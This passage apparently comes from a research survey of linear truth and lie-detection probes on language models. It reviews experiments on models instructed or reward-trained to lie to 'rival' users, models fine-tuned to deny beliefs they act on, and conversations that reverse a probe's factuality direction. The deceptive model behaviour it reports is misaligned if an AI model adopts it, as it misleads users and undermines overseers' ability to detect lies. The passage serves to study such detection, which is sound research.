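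The answer word could also account for much of the 0.82. Half of the instructions to lie in the trivia test told the model to keep up the lie when challenged. If models confessed in the other half and never confessed falsely, a detector that only looked for the confession would catch 50% of the lies and flag no honest answers, giving it a balanced accuracy of 0.75.

In the persona test in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, a probe using the follow-up question "Did you lie?" had an AUROC of 0.901 when each answer followed the system prompt that had produced it, but only 0.328 when both answers followed the character's prompt. One possible reason is that a model playing a flat-earther treats "the Earth is a globe" as the lie because it contradicts the character's beliefs. The probe would then measure whether an answer fits those beliefs.

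### When the answer and the probe disagree

Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Is Sting a police officer?", while a probe on the same model favours "no". *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to argue that such disagreements can have explanations other than the model knowing the truth and withholding it. The paper compares answers and probes for two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three datasets. The table shows the percentage correct for GPT-J.

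| Dataset | Model's answer | Probe | Weighted average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ (science exam questions) | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK (true and false claims) | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

They divided the disagreements by how confident the model's answer and the probe each were. In confabulation, the model confidently gives a wrong answer while the probe has low confidence. In heterogeneity, the answer and the probe are each more accurate on different questions, so averaging them can help. They reserve "deception" for cases where the probe is confidently right and the answer is confidently wrong, but say that even this is not enough to show that a model believes one thing and chooses to say another. Such cases were rare except on CREAK, where the probe also made many confident errors.

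Liu and colleagues attribute much of the probes' advantage to calibration, which means that answers given a 70% probability should be right about 70% of the time. The probes had also trained on labelled examples from each dataset, while the models answered without any. When they fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-and-answer pairs, its answers beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK.

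The answer format may explain some of the remaining gap. On CREAK, Liu and colleagues compared the probabilities of "true" and "false" using a single prompt template, and GPT-J's answers were barely better than chance. A strong bias towards one word could produce that score even if the model ranked the claims fairly well. They expected better prompts to change the pattern of disagreements substantially, especially on this dataset.

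Later work looks at where disagreements come from. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares probes and truth judgements before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It argues that post-training changes how a model reads out what it represents. If so, the readout can produce a wrong answer even when the representation is intact. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* adds that post-training can also change the representation. Probes transferred better between factual truth and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in base models than in chat models.

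A probe's score can also change during a conversation, so it isn't necessarily a stable reference for checking an answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) trained a probe on a model's first reply, froze it, and tracked its score after the user spoke again. In Qwen2.5-7B, the score moved with the answer the model kept. Lampinen and colleagues found that some conversations can even reverse a factuality direction.

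The most direct test of the "deception" reading needs models that hold a belief and deny it. *Did you lie?* trained 13 models to do this, for example by acting on the belief that the user is female while claiming not to know. The researchers used the models' written reasoning, which the probes did not read, as evidence of the belief. The follow-up probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.65 on these models, compared with 0.81 on prompted lies. When the researchers put the instructions about gender in the prompt of a model without this training, the probe reached 0.85. The lower accuracy therefore seems to come from training the model to lie, not from that kind of lie being harder to detect.

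### Typos, word order and translation

Changing the statement itself can also make a probe perform worse. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered statements in ways that mostly keep their meaning. They added typos and stray punctuation, reordered words to sound like the *Star Wars* character Yoda, and translated statements into French and Spanish. They also tested negated statements, with the true and false labels swapped.

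Unlike in most of the experiments above, they trained a new probe on each altered set. A new probe can learn a direction that has moved, so a drop in AUROC means that true and false statements have become harder to separate with that kind of probe.

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probes' AUROC was at least 0.96 on simple statements and fell as the text became more surprising to the model. The model's own true/false judgements, made after six solved examples, worsened even faster. Translation, however, lowered AUROC without making the text measurably more surprising. Negation had no effect on the non-linear probe, which suggests that the earlier failures on negated statements came from how the probes had been trained and not from missing information in the model.

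Haller and colleagues conclude that models' representations of truth depend on how closely a statement superficially resembles their training data. They found much the same decline when they kept only exam questions that the model had originally answered correctly. But a typo in "Krasnodar" may also stop the model from recognising the city, leaving it unable to judge the statement even if its knowledge of Krasnodar is sound. The results fit this explanation as well, because the probes and the model's own judgements got worse together.

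They report the steepest decline for the largest model they tested, Llama-3.1-70B, with a slope of −1.53, and almost none for Gemma-3-4B, with a slope of −0.07. These slopes are hard to compare because the paper calls them standardised, but with a single predictor, a slope standardised on both variables can't go below −1.

None of the changes resembles an ordinary paraphrase, such as turning "Paris is in France" into "France's cities include Paris". Haller and colleagues left these out because it is hard to automatically generate paraphrases that keep the same meaning but use unusual enough wording.

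## A secret-bit game that separates truth from the required answer

In most of the experiments so far, the true answer was also the answer the model was supposed to give. Jayabahu designed a small game in which the two can match or differ. It tests the common inference that a model that has learned to deceive has hidden or lost the truth if a truth probe scores below chance on it. In this game, one probe scores close to 0 on a model that always lies to rivals, but another probe recovers the truth perfectly from the same activations.

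### One pair of trials

The system prompt states a secret bit, a value of 0 or 1, for example by saying that an access flag is set to 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It must answer in a letter code that changes on every trial. The table shows the labels for two trials that differ only in the word "ally" or "rival", with L for 0 and K for 1.

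| Label | What it records | Ally trial | Rival trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | the secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | the bit the model should report | 1 | 0 |
| Answer token | whether the letter for that bit comes first (0) or second (1) in the alphabet | 0 (K) | 1 (L) |
| Actual answer | the bit the model reports | depends on the model | depends on the model |

If the code were K for 0 and L for 1, the token labels would swap and the first two rows would stay the same. Over many trials, the letter is therefore almost uncorrelated with the prescribed answer, with correlations between −0.05 and −0.01 in the main experiments.

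### Why one probe has two names

On ally trials, truth and the prescribed answer are always equal. Training a truth probe on these trials therefore uses the same activations and labels as training a prescribed-answer probe, so the same algorithm produces the same probe. Testing that probe on new ally trials can't show whether it detects truth or the prescribed answer.

On rival trials, the two labels are opposites. Suppose the probe gives scores of 0.3 and 0.2 to two rival trials where the true bit is 1, and scores of 0.9 and 0.25 to two where it is 0. The trial with a true bit of 1 scores higher in only one of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC for truth is 0.25. The prescribed answer is 1 on the other two trials, which score higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC for the prescribed answer is 0.75. Every pair that counts for one label counts against the other, and a tie counts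 half for each. It follows that

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for truth

This holds for any model, because it depends only on the labels. Jayabahu checked it in 751 combinations of model and layer and found no deviation beyond rounding error, which confirms only that the code works. A probe that scores 0.006 for truth therefore scores 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

The equation doesn't say which of the two scores will be high. For that, let **t** be the change in the activation when the true bit goes from 0 to 1, and **a** the change when the answer the model is preparing goes from 0 to 1. Suppose that the two simply add and that the model plays the game perfectly. The difference in means between trials with a true bit of 1 and those with 0 is then

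ally trials: **t** + **a**

rival trials: **t** − **a**

A probe along **t** + **a** ranks the rival averages correctly only if **t** is longer than **a**. The algebra is the same as for a probe trained on affirmative statements and tested on negated ones. Training on equal numbers of ally and rival trials, with truth as the label, cancels **a** and leaves **t**, which ranks both roles correctly if **t** and **a** are perpendicular. Jayabahu's probes use logistic regression, so they may not follow these averages exactly.

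### Training on both roles

Jayabahu instructed some models to lie to rivals and trained others to play the game through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. The original rewards were +1 for telling an ally the truth, −1 for lying to an ally, +1.5 for lying to a rival, and −2 for telling a rival the truth.

The table compares probes trained only on ally trials with probes trained on both ally and rival trials (mixed fitting). All the probes read the last token of the prompt at the final layer, and the scores are AUROCs for truth on new rival trials.

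| Model | False answers to rivals | Ally-fitted probe | Mixed-fitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, reward-trained, average of three runs | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained, larger training steps and batches | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reward-trained, revised rewards | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
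| Mistral-7B, reward-trained | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

In the reward-trained Gemma, the mixed-fitted probe reached 1.000 by layer 4 and stayed there. The ally-fitted probe also worked well up to layer 16, but in one run it fell to 0.354 at layer 26 and 0.008 at layer 27.

Reversing the ally-fitted probe would also give a nearly perfect score on rival trials, but it would get the ally trials wrong. The cosine similarity between the ally-fitted and mixed-fitted probes at the final layer was 0.53 to 0.59 in four reward-trained models, so the mixed-fitted probe isn't just a reversed copy, which would have a similarity of −1. But Jayabahu did not keep the mixed-fitted probes' scores on new ally trials, so there is no direct confirmation that they work for both roles.

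Mixed fitting also used 700 trials instead of about 350, and it included rival trials labelled with the true bit. The results show that a linear probe can still recover the bit from a model that always lies to rivals, but because both things changed at once, they don't show how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels. Mixed fitting also needs labelled lies, which someone monitoring a model that nobody has yet caught lying might not have.

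The two models in the last two rows have error rates near 50% because they gave rivals the same answer on every trial. Llama always reported 1, which is true about half the time. The prescribed answer was still the opposite of the truth, so an ally-fitted probe that tracked it should have scored close to 0, but the probes scored 0.815 and 0.969. This suggests that ally-fitted probes pick up the answer the model is about to give, not the one the task requires. An instructed Mistral model fits this explanation too. It lied to every rival and its ally-fitted probe scored 0.970, but it told allies the truth only 53% of the time, so its own answers hardly correlated with truth in the training data. A direct test would score one probe against both labels on trials where the model disobeys, but Jayabahu doesn't report one.

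In eight comparisons using models other than Llama-3.1-8B, the reward-trained and instructed versions both played perfectly, and the ally-fitted probe scored 0.000 for both. The scores differed for Llama-3.1-8B in a version of the game where it answered with the digit itself. There, the probe scored 0.000 after reward training and 0.985 to 0.998 with an instruction. But the instructed model was also less reliable, lying to rivals only 73.5% of the time, so reward training may not explain the difference.

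### Removing the answer token's direction

The changing code prevents the probe from succeeding just by learning that one letter means 1. In the reward-trained Mistral, a separate probe identified the prescribed letter with an AUROC of 0.975 at the final layer, where the truth probe scored 1.000. Linear probes could therefore read the truth and the letter separately from that layer's activations.

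When the model answers with the digit itself, the prescribed answer again determines the token. To test whether this explained the results, Jayabahu took the vectors that convert final-layer activations into scores for "0" and "1". The difference between them gives the direction that separates the two answers. Removing this direction and training new ally-fitted probes changed almost nothing. The score stayed at 0.000 for a reward-trained Gemma and went from 0.998 to 0.997 for an instructed Llama. The probes therefore didn't need that direction, but other directions could still encode the coming answer, so this control doesn't rule out that the probes were detecting it.

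### When two labels agree only most of the time

Labels can also be partly aliased. The deception probes that Natarajan and colleagues tested, for example, learn to recognise a deceptive instruction, which isn't the same as a lie. If each instruction appears equally often, the labels "told to lie" and "lied" agree on a share of trials equal to

½[(1 − d_h) + d_d]

where d_h is how often the model lies under the honest instruction and d_d is how often it lies under the deceptive one. For one Llama model the rates were 11.8% and 68.8%, so the labels agreed on ½(0.882 + 0.688) = 78.5% of trials. A Gemma model obeyed both instructions perfectly, so its labels agreed on every trial.

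Only trials where the two labels disagree can show which one a probe tracks. If the labels agree 95% of the time, it takes about 500 trials to get 25 disagreements, and if they always agree, no number of trials is enough. Jayabahu trained instruction probes on four wordings and tested whether they could detect Gemma's actual lies under a fifth wording. The final-layer AUROC was 0.607 for one held-out wording and 0.080 for another. The other three had too few trials where Gemma did not follow the instruction. A probe that detects the instruction to lie may therefore score actual lies either above or below truthful answers.

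### Refitting the probe or freezing it

Researchers comparing several prompts can train a new probe for each one or apply one frozen probe to all of them. Jayabahu tried both on instructed Llama-3.1-8B, using 15 wordings of the instruction to lie to rivals. The frozen probe, trained on ally trials with one wording, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on rival trials with the other 14. The new probes scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on the same trials.

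The gap between the refitted and frozen probes was largest under a strongly worded instruction to lie on every rival request. The refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same rival trials, although both classified every held-out ally trial correctly. How often the model lied doesn't explain the low refitted score, because under another wording it lied to rivals at nearly the same rate (about 80%) and that wording's refitted probe scored 0.998.

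The same simple model shows how this can happen. Let **t** = (2, 0) throughout, and suppose a stronger instruction changes **a** from (0, 1) to (0, 3). The frozen probe is (2, 1) and the refitted probe is (2, 3). Both rank the average ally activations correctly under the new instruction. On rival trials, where the difference is now (2, −3), the frozen probe gives 4 − 3 = 1 and the refitted probe gives 4 − 9 = −5. Because **t** hasn't changed, the refitted probe's negative score doesn't mean that the language model no longer represents the truth.

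A frozen probe can fail for the opposite reason, when the task changes the direction that carries truth. Jayabahu applied a mixed-fitted probe from the main game to a version in which the model has to work out the bit. On the reward-trained Gemma, the frozen probe's score fell to 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000 by layer 24. Someone using only the frozen probe might have concluded that the truth was missing.

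A frozen score shows whether the old direction still works, and a refitted score shows what the same training procedure finds under the new condition. Neither alone shows whether the model's representation of truth has changed. Jayabahu recommends reporting both before interpreting a difference.

### The better probe has less effect on the answer

Jayabahu then steered the instructed Gemma at layer 32 by adding and subtracting different multiples of both kinds of probe direction. The table shows how often the model told a rival the truth.

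| True bit | No steering | Range with the ally-fitted direction | Range with the mixed-fitted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 16–93% | 37–52% |
| 0 | 0% | 0–11% | 0% |

The ally-fitted direction detects truth less well on rival trials, but it had the larger effect. This makes sense if it is roughly **t** + **a** and the mixed-fitted direction is closer to **t**, because only the ally-fitted direction would then directly shift the answer.

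Even the larger effect could come from a push towards answering "1" rather than from greater honesty. Without steering, the model told rivals "1" every time the bit was 0 and 42% of the time when the bit was 1. Pushing it towards "1" would make it truthful more often when the bit is 1, and couldn't make it more truthful when the bit is 0. In the version where the model had to work out the bit, steering with the ally-fitted direction usually raised truthfulness for one value of the bit and lowered it for the other, as an answer bias would. But adding a real truth feature with the same sign on every trial could produce the same pattern, so this test can't distinguish the two explanations.

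The mixed-fitted direction had even less effect on the reward-trained Gemma. It made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful, even when the added vector was longer than a typical activation. The difference between the directions also depended on the layer. In the instructed Gemma, the two were almost identical at layers 8 and 16 and had similar effects. At layer 40 they differed, but neither had much effect.

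Ablation didn't settle whether the model uses the bit. Removing the probe direction left the model's behaviour unchanged, but a new probe could still recover the bit perfectly, so the ablation had not removed the information. A probe score of 1.000 shows only that the bit is available.

### A bit the model has to work out

The most important limitation of the main game is that the prompt states the bit. A perfectly accurate probe might only be detecting a "1" copied from the prompt, which would be weak evidence of what the model believes. Jayabahu also tested a version in which the prompt never states the bit. In one example, queue P holds 74 items, queue Q holds 21, and the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q, so the bit is 0. Other prompts reverse the rule or the quantities.

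| Rule | P holds more | P holds fewer |
|---|---|---|
| The bit is 1 if P holds more | 1 | 0 |
| The bit is 1 if P holds fewer | 0 | 1 |

A linear probe can't produce this pattern just by adding a score for which queue is longer to a score for the rule. The two cells with a 1 together contain each queue order and each rule once, and so do the two cells with a 0. Both pairs therefore have the same average score, whatever weights the probe uses.

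In instructed Gemma-2-9B, probes decoded both ingredients perfectly at layers 8 and 16, but the mixed-fitted probe for the bit was close to chance at those layers. It reached 1.000 by layer 24, but could decode the bit by layer 4 when the prompt stated it. This delay is evidence that the probe wasn't decoding a copied digit. A probe trained on two of the prompt templates also worked on the other two, scoring between 0.93 and 0.98 from layer 28 on, though the templates require the same kind of comparison.

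As a control, Jayabahu trained a probe only on trials with the "more" rule, which ties the bit to which quantity is larger. On trials with the reversed rule, this probe scored 0.000 at layers 16 and 20. The bit matched a fact in the prompt during training instead of an answer, but the effect was the same.

This version doesn't reproduce the main result. In one set of 1,000 trials, the instructed Gemma lied to rivals only 54.5% of the time and answered 73.3% of ally trials correctly. Its ally-fitted probe scored between 0.374 and 0.551, so it did not invert nearly as strongly as in the main game. Three attempts at reward training also failed to teach models to treat allies and rivals differently when the models had to infer the bit. There is still no example of a reward-trained model that reliably lies about something it has inferred while a probe detects the truth.

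### Middle layers and the "quirky" models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, had already noticed the same ambiguity. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contains "Bob". Bob's mistakes are plausible errors rather than exact opposites of the truth. In arithmetic, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he would accept 37 + 15 = 62.

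They trained probes on prompts with Alice, where the correct answer is also the model's output, and tested them on prompts with Bob. In the middle layers, the probes' predictions usually matched the correct answer, but in later layers they sometimes matched the model's output instead. Their best probing method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used for training.

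This suggests a remedy that needs no labelled lies. Mallen and colleagues choose the earliest layer where a probe does nearly as well on Alice's prompts as it does at its best layer. This could also help in the secret-bit game when the bit is stated, because ally-fitted probes tracked the truth at layers before those where they inverted. But it would not have helped when the instructed Gemma had to infer the bit, because the ally-fitted probe did not score well at any layer that Jayabahu sampled.

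CCS was also sensitive to the prompt template. On Mistral-7B, it recovered 67% of the gap for hard questions with a single template, none of it with a mixture of templates, and 52% when every template ended with "Is the statement factually correct?" Logistic regression on ordinary prompts varied much less, recovering 63%, 70% and 57% in the same three settings.

### Correct answers that the model rejects

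In these experiments, the model has usually been given the true answer or trained to produce it. On ordinary questions, it may be unable to judge whether its answer is right. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) separates the correctness of an answer from the model's judgement of it. The models answered questions about mathematics or film casts and then judged whether their answer was correct. Lu kept one correct and one wrong answer per question, and only if the model was confident in both judgements. The table shows the number of answers of each type for two of the models.

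| Answer | Model's judgement | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B, films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | correct | 2,139 | 927 |
| Correct | wrong | 168 | 1,853 |
| Wrong | correct | 1,719 | 293 |
| Wrong | wrong | 588 | 2,487 |

Half of the answers in each set were correct, but Qwen accepted 84% of its answers and Llama only 22%. Their judgements therefore reflect a strong bias, towards accepting for Qwen and towards rejecting for Llama, as well as any knowledge of which answers are right.

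The middle two rows separate the two labels. A correctness probe should score correct answers that the model rejects above wrong answers that it accepts. Lu trained a difference-in-means probe on correct and wrong answers in one subject and tested it on the other, in both directions and for four models. In all eight tests, the probe ranked the accepted wrong answers higher more often than not, with AUROCs between 0.567 and 0.874 for that order. The probe was applied at the end of the answer, before the question about correctness, so it couldn't have been detecting a "Yes" or "No" that the model was about to give.

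Lu then used all four types of answer to estimate separate directions for correctness and self-judgement. On the middle two types in the other subject, the self-judgement direction scored between 0.572 and 0.928 for the model's judgement. The correctness direction scored between 0.167 and 0.441 for correctness, worse than chance. The correctness direction may still have contained part of the self-judgement direction, since giving both labels equal weight doesn't stop the two directions from overlapping.

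As a further control, Lu applied the directions to multiple-choice questions and replaced "Yes" and "No" in the self-judgement with X and Y, swapping which letter meant "Yes". The self-judgement direction still transferred better in all 16 comparisons, although four were inconclusive because very few correct answers had been rejected. The result therefore doesn't depend on the word "Yes", but the direction could still represent the model's willingness to approve an answer.

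Lu's selected answers show that a probe can transfer between subjects without tracking correctness, although they don't show how common such conflicts are in ordinary use. This failure to track correctness is a serious problem for anyone who wants to catch a model's confident mistakes. It is less serious for the claim that probes detect beliefs, because a model that wrongly believes its answer is correct should represent it as true. However, Lu notes that the judgements might reflect endorsement or commitment to an answer as well as an assessment of whether it is correct.

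## Opposite-day prompts and conversations that reverse a factuality direction

Jayabahu's game separates truth from the required answer with a made-up secret. Lampinen and colleagues do the same with ordinary facts by telling a model that today is opposite day. They use these prompts to train a probe meant to identify factual answers even when the prompt requires wrong ones. But after a long conversation about consciousness or chakras, the probe scores false answers about that topic above true ones, though it still works on general questions.

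### Training on normal days and opposite days

The main model is Gemma 3 27B, an open chat model from Google. To get equal numbers of "yes" and "no" questions, the researchers had a language model write questions and then rewrite each one so that the other answer was correct, and they filtered the results by hand. The generic questions cover basic science and the model's identity ("Are you a large language model?"), and other sets cover the topic of each conversation. The probe reads the activation on the answer word, once with "Yes" filled in and once with "No".

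The first probe used only questions with no earlier text. The researchers then put an opposite-day prompt before new questions. This prompt tells the model to give the opposite of the real answer and includes two examples. In one, the model says that the Earth is larger than the Sun. The instruction alone made the probe much worse at separating factual from non-factual answers, and adding the examples reversed its scores. A probe for ethical answers reversed in the same way.

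The table shows why, using the question "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?"

| Prompt | Answer filled in | Is it factual? | Does the prompt call for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | No | yes | yes |
| Normal | Yes | no | no |
| Opposite day | No | yes | no |
| Opposite day | Yes | no | yes |

The first probe's training data contains only the kinds of example in the first two rows, where the last two columns cannot be distinguished. The researchers therefore trained a second probe on all four kinds of example, labelled by fact, and used it for the main conversation experiments.

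This training separates facts from obedience to an instruction, but it may still confound facts with what the speaker would sincerely endorse. When a model says on opposite day that the Earth is larger than the Sun, the answer is part of a game, and nothing in the prompt suggests that the speaker believes it. In all four rows, the factual answer is also the one the speaker would sincerely endorse. A probe could therefore learn sincere endorsement instead of fact, and the two labels would differ only when the speaker seems to mean something false.

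### Which questions reverse during a conversation

One of the two main conversations is a published exchange in which a user talks with a model about its consciousness. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Gemma didn't write either conversation, but the researchers replayed both to Gemma as if it had written the model's replies, and asked their questions at different points.

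The margin summarises the probe's scores. It is the factual answer's score minus the other answer's score, summed over the questions. If the factual answer scores 3 and the other scores −2, that question contributes 5. Lowering both scores by 4 leaves the contribution at 5, while swapping them makes it −5. The margin therefore detects a reversal but not an equal shift in both scores.

During both conversations, the margin stayed roughly the same for generic questions but became negative for questions about the topic. The table shows how often Gemma's own answers were factual.

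| Questions | No earlier text | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | not reported | 0% |

The percentages for consciousness match 19, 10 and 8 correct answers out of 22, so the topic sets may be small. The chakras result is easier to interpret than the consciousness result, because the "factual" answer to a question like "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences) is disputable.

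The generic questions may have stayed stable partly because the researchers chose a layer where the probe did well on held-out generic questions, including when those questions followed the conversations. But the topic questions scored below the generic ones at every layer where the probe worked reliably, so the difference between them doesn't depend on that choice.

In both conversations, a probe trained without the opposite-day examples gave similar results to one trained with them. The reversal therefore isn't just the effect of telling the model to answer wrongly.

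The researchers also tried several variations.

| Variation | Effect on the probe's scores for topic questions |
|---|---|
| Gemma writes its own replies about consciousness | similar reversal |
| Two copies of a model argue for and against being conscious | scores swing back and forth with the side being played |
| After the chakras conversation, the model criticises its earlier replies | partial recovery, but the margin does not become positive |
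| The model has written a story about a civilisation inside the Sun | very little change |
| The model has written a story about a conscious model with its own name | some change, but much less than in the conversations |
| Gemma 3 12B instead of 27B | somewhat weaker reversal |
| Gemma 3 4B instead of 27B | little change |

The opposite-day reversal also appeared in Qwen3 14B, but the conversation results come only from Gemma models. Qwen answered just 52.2% of the consciousness questions factually with no earlier text, so there was no reliable baseline for measuring a reversal. CCS probes were less stable than the supervised ones. Of 100 CCS runs, 70 reached at least 90% on generic questions asked alone, but many of those 70 fell below chance on generic questions after a conversation.

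### Steering just before the answer

The activations on "Yes" and "No" come after the answer, so changing them can't show what causes it. For steering, Lampinen and colleagues trained a separate probe on the token just before the answer to predict whether the answer to a generic question is "yes" or "no". They call this probe's direction "behavioural factuality". The training again included opposite-day prompts, but the paper doesn't make clear whether those questions were labelled with the true answer or the reversed one. Only labelling them with the true answer would separate that answer from the word the model is about to produce.

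With no earlier text, steering along this direction made Gemma lean towards "yes" on all the questions. The same steering still pushed Gemma towards "yes" after the consciousness conversation, but towards "no" after the chakras conversation. Testing a steering vector in one long conversation therefore doesn't show what it will do in another.

These results describe the model's answers, and alone they give little evidence about its beliefs. A model that came to believe in physical chakras should move towards "no" on "Is it a myth that chakras are physical structures in the body?", so a lean towards "yes" on every question doesn't reflect any consistent view of chakras. Such a lean also leaves average accuracy roughly unchanged on a balanced set, since it corrects some answers and makes others wrong.

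The effect could reverse because the model uses the same information differently in the two contexts. After the chakras conversation, Gemma gave the non-factual answer to every chakras question. If the direction represents "the true answer is yes" and the model is giving the opposite of the true answer, strengthening the direction would produce more "no" answers. The consciousness conversation reversed fewer answers, which may be why it did not reverse the steering effect. If this explanation is right, steering under an opposite-day prompt would also push answers towards "no".

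The steering experiments don't test whether the direction that reversed on the answer words affects the model's behaviour. The researchers point out that the two directions come from different tokens, which play different roles in the model's computation.

### Did the view change, or the role, or the probe?

A reversed margin could mean that the conversation changed the model's view. If so, the new view should persist when the conversation's tone changes and affect more than yes/no answers. For example, a model that now believes in chakras should rely on them when choosing a treatment. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) looks for this kind of change by measuring a model's stated beliefs and chosen actions both before and after it processes a long context.

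Lampinen and colleagues favour the explanation that the model is playing a role. If so, the probe's scores should follow whichever character is speaking and return to normal when the role ends. The swings during the argument fit this well, since the model would otherwise have to change its view every time the speaker changed. The weak effect of the stories also fits, because the model is writing them as an author rather than playing a character. The scores recovered only partly after the model criticised its replies, which fits less well, although one exchange may not have been enough to end the role.

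But playing a role doesn't always reverse a truth probe's scores. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* had models speak as historical figures such as Darwin and scored claims that those people would have believed but that are now known to be false. On a scale where 0 is the model's average false statement and 1 its average true one, training Llama-3.3-70B on a character's answers raised the scores of these claims by only 0.05. When the researchers inserted such a claim as the model's own answer and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree," the model defended it 14% of the time. The model used the claim to reason about a later question 35% of the time.

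They compared this with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly in many other areas. False claims that denied or excused historical atrocities rose by 0.28 on the same scale. Across a wider set of false claims, the model defended 56% and reasoned from 82%. The two experiments used different claims, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they illustrate what stronger evidence for a changed view would look like. There are no tests of this kind for the reversed margins in Gemma.

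*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* also tested Gemma 3 27B, using characters such as a flat-earther. Its probe, trained partly on instructed wrong answers, kept an AUROC of at least 0.900 even when both answers came after the character's prompt. The probe also scored 1.000 on Llama-3.3-70B when the prompt gave a character a private false belief, such as "Nora believes 7 × 6 = 13", without telling the model to express it. So the same model can play someone who believes falsehoods while a probe still ranks the true answers higher. The difference may come from the long conversation, the use of "Yes" and "No" instead of full sentences, or reading the answer word instead of the marker after it. Running that probe on the chakras conversation would help narrow this down.

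The remaining possibility is that the direction no longer represents the same thing in the new context. The model might still represent the correct answer, but along a different direction from the old probe's. If so, a new probe trained on some of the topic questions within the conversation should find the correct answers to the others. If the change affected all questions, the old probe would also have failed on generic questions in the same conversation. It did not, so the change would have to be specific to the topic.

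Other work suggests that context affects these directions more generally. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) finds that a single premise can change a probe's output. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, tried to measure the change as an angle. They told four models to support or refute a statement, with and without a background text. For each statement, they subtracted the activation before a false reply from the activation before a true one, then compared the vector obtained with the text to the one obtained without it. The two vectors were nearly perpendicular in early layers and closest in direction in the middle layers, but the average angle never reached zero. It was larger when the text contradicted what the model had learned in training.

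However, this angle measures how the text changes the effect of being told to support or refute a statement, which may have nothing to do with truth. For a true statement, the vector is the "support" activation minus the "refute" activation, and for a false statement it is the reverse. Switching a statement's truth label reverses both the vector with the text and the vector without it, so the angle between them would be the same even if every label were wrong.

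### A probe that follows the answer the model keeps

*Not One Belief* suggests that a score can also change because the probe follows the answer the model is sticking to. A user's reply usually combines a speech act, such as agreeing or objecting, with an answer string, meaning any specific answer the reply contains. The study separates the two. Qwen2.5-7B first answered 200 trivia questions, getting 119 right and 81 wrong, and then received different replies. The table shows the results.

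| User's reply | Wrong answers that became correct | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 |
| Agrees | 2 | 8 |
| Objects without giving an answer | 12 | 71 |
| States the correct answer | 57 | 10 |
| Objects and gives the correct answer | 65 | 15 |
| States a wrong answer | 1 | 77 |
| Objects and gives a wrong answer | 0 | 30 |

Errors were rarely corrected unless the user supplied the correct answer. The paper concludes that a model's answer changes because of the answer text in the user's message, not because of the speech act, such as objecting. This holds only for correcting errors. Objections that contained no answer turned 71 correct answers into wrong ones, more than objections that contained a wrong answer did.

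To see how a probe responds, the researcher trained one to predict whether the model's first answer was correct, using last-layer activations averaged over the answer's tokens. The probe then stayed frozen while the conversation continued. Its output, between 0 and 1, changed as follows:

- It rose by 0.38 when the user asked again and the model's answer stayed wrong.
- It rose by 0.64 when the user objected and gave the correct answer, and the model switched to it.
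- It fell by 0.35 when the user talked the model out of a correct answer.

A truth probe's score should also rise in the second case and fall in the third, so only the first case suggests that the probe follows something else. These figures come from questions in the probe's training data, but on questions outside that data the score still rose by 0.32, and by 0.20 in Llama-3-8B. The result did not hold on new questions for the other four models tested this way, and in three of them the score fell when the user asked again.

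A simpler explanation for the rise in Qwen2.5-7B is that being asked again shifts every score upwards before the probe maps it to the range from 0 to 1. Wrong answers would then rise, while correct answers would have almost no room to, perhaps because their scores were already close to 1. Across all 200 questions, the average score rose by 0.15 when the user asked again, which is what 81 wrong answers rising by 0.38 would produce alone, so the correct answers barely moved. If this explanation is right, the probe would need a new threshold for the second turn, but might still rank correct answers above wrong ones.

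The paper reports an AUROC only for the case where the user objects and gives a wrong answer. In that case, it fell from 0.848 to 0.649 on new questions. Shifting all scores equally wouldn't change the AUROC, so the probe did get worse at ranking answers after misleading pressure. Without an AUROC for the other cases, we can't tell whether the same happened there or the scores only shifted equally. The study didn't test steering, so it doesn't show whether the direction helps keep an answer in place or only changes along with it.

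The same idea could apply to Gemma's conversations, where the probe might follow the answer the model would now give. But this doesn't fit Lampinen and colleagues' finding that, after the model criticised its chakras replies, the margin on generic questions shrank even though 94.8% of its answers to those questions were still factual. A more direct check would compare the consciousness questions that Gemma still answered factually after the conversation with those it didn't. If the probe follows the model's answers, it should reverse only on the second group.

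## Steering a model's true/false or yes/no verdict

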